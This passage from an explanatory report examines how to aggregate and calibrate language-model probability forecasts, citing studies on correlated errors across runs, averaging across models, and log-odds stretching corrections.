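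Questions that call for rough numerical estimates, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference, allow a more direct measurement of shared error. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) put 529 such questions to ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and measured each error in powers of ten. The errors in two separate answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of between 0.70 and 0.95. At a correlation of 0.70, an unlimited number of answers is equivalent to 1/0.70, or about 1.4, independent ones. At 0.95, it is equivalent to about 1.05.

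Averaged over the models, about 87% of the squared error was shared by all of a model's answers to the same question, so repeating the question could remove at most 13%. The typical error fell from 1.84 powers of ten with one answer to 1.73 with five and 1.71 with thirty. Raising the temperature didn't help. In the four models tested, it widened the scatter by 30% to 70%, but the correlations stayed between 0.83 and 0.98.

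These numbers may not carry over to probability forecasts by leading models. The models tested were small, and the prompts told them to answer before explaining, which gives runs less opportunity to diverge. Implausible values in the answer key also caused some of the shared error. Without the suspect questions, the shared part was still 82%.

A high correlation between errors limits how accurate an average of reports can become, but it doesn't prevent recovering a credence. If a model had a mistaken credence and reported it perfectly every time, its errors would have a correlation of 1, and one report would be enough to recover the credence. The correlation would also be 1 if the model repeated a number unrelated to its credence, so measuring errors against the truth can't distinguish the two cases.

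### Averaging over different models

Different models share less of their error than runs of one model do. In the same experiment, the persistent errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.63, ranging from 0.46 to 0.77. The highest correlation was between two sizes of Qwen3, which presumably had similar training. Fortuna and Bertalanič then averaged one answer from each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The typical error was 1.45 powers of ten, compared with 1.68 for thirty answers from the best of the five.

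A forecaster limited to five calls may do better to spread them over five models. Even a less accurate source can help if its errors are different. On the prediction-market questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better), but an average with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster and the rest on the market price scored 0.106.

An average over models estimates the correct probability and not, as noted earlier, any one model's credence. Weights chosen for accuracy make this plainer. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for one probability each on 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold, without a search tool. Models can remember the outcome of an event that took place before their training data ends. GPT-5.2, for example, was right on 78% of the questions settled before its training cutoff and on 51% of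 the later ones. A remembered result can be a genuine credence, but it is no test of forecasting, so the main comparison used only the 94 questions settled after every model's cutoff:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
| Mean of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Small neural network trained on earlier questions | 0.264 |
| Always reporting 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Weighted sum fitted to earlier questions | 0.241 |

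Each of the 15 models scored worse than the neural network, and therefore worse than always reporting 0.5. The mean scored better than a typical model, as it must, but was still a bad forecast. Only the weighted sum beat 0.5, and only slightly, so much of its advantage over the mean could come from avoiding extreme probabilities.

Nine of the 15 weights in that sum were negative, so the combined forecast falls when any of those nine models reports a higher probability. It therefore can't be an estimate of any of those models' credences. Negative weights can still be useful if a model's errors reveal something about the errors of the others, and the size of the weights did follow the independence of each model's errors more closely than its accuracy.

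Douven also found a formula that uses only two models and scored 0.243. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and treats the difference as log-odds. If both models report 0.9, the difference is 0 and the combined forecast is 0.5. The formula cannot produce a forecast below 0.27 or above 0.73, which again suggests that caution accounts for much of its success.

### Correcting the average for calibration

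The largest improvement to the AIA Forecaster's averages came from changing them after the fact. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge towards 0.5, giving a forecast of perhaps 0.6 for an event with a probability of 0.85. They therefore stretched each average away from 0.5:

log-odds of corrected forecast = √3 × log-odds of average.

The log-odds multiplier of √3, about 1.73, comes from earlier theoretical work, not from the paper's own data. It changes 0.60 to 0.67 and 0.90 to 0.98, and leaves 0.50 unchanged. Applying it lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger improvement than averaging ten runs gave.

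Stretching the mean can work partly because different runs may find different evidence. Suppose two clues about the bill are independent, and each would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.70. If one run finds the first clue and another finds the second, both report 0.70, and so their mean is 0.70. Someone with both clues should add their log-odds and arrive at 0.84, which is a better forecast than either run could make. Stretching the mean brings it closer to 0.84 but further from either run's credence, which was 0.70 because each run had seen only one clue.

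Hedging raises a similar problem even when every run has the same evidence. A model that reports 0.6 when 0.85 is correct may have a credence of 0.85 and understate it, or its credence may be 0.6. Stretching the report to 0.67 moves it towards the credence in the first case and away from it in the second, but improves the score equally in both. Alur and colleagues describe models that justify a forecast of 0.95 for an outcome that is certain by arguing that "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe". This sounds like caution about reporting, but the model could also be using the argument to form its credence. Outcomes can't show which it is doing, although bets might.

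A researcher can also fit the correction to past outcomes instead of choosing it in advance. In the invented case, bills with a mean report of 0.72 pass 45% of the time, so a well-fitted correction replaces 0.72 with 0.45. This matches the pass rate, but the model's credence is 0.60, so the estimate of that credence goes from 0.12 too high to 0.15 too low. Fitting to outcomes removes any distortion in the model's reports, but it also removes the model's mistakes about the world, which are part of its credence.

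Corrections can also make scores worse. Alur and colleagues obtained a score of 0.1071 when they fitted the multiplier to other questions from the same set, but 0.1104 when they fitted it to a different collection. Yuan and colleagues found that a fixed correction worsened another system's scores in tests on GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues compared several fitted corrections across three models and eight collections. Multiplying the log-odds by a single number improved the average Brier score from 0.253 to 0.237, but a correction that could also shift them up or down worsened it to 0.267. The shift probably worsened the score because the share of events that happen differs between collections, and half of the tests used corrections fitted to other collections.

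To move an average towards the credence, a researcher would have to fit the correction to the model's decisions instead of to outcomes. For example, whenever its reports for a bill average 0.72, a model might pay at most 60 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the bill passes. If the model's attitude to risk doesn't explain this, the correction should turn 0.72 into 0.60, regardless of how many of the bills pass.
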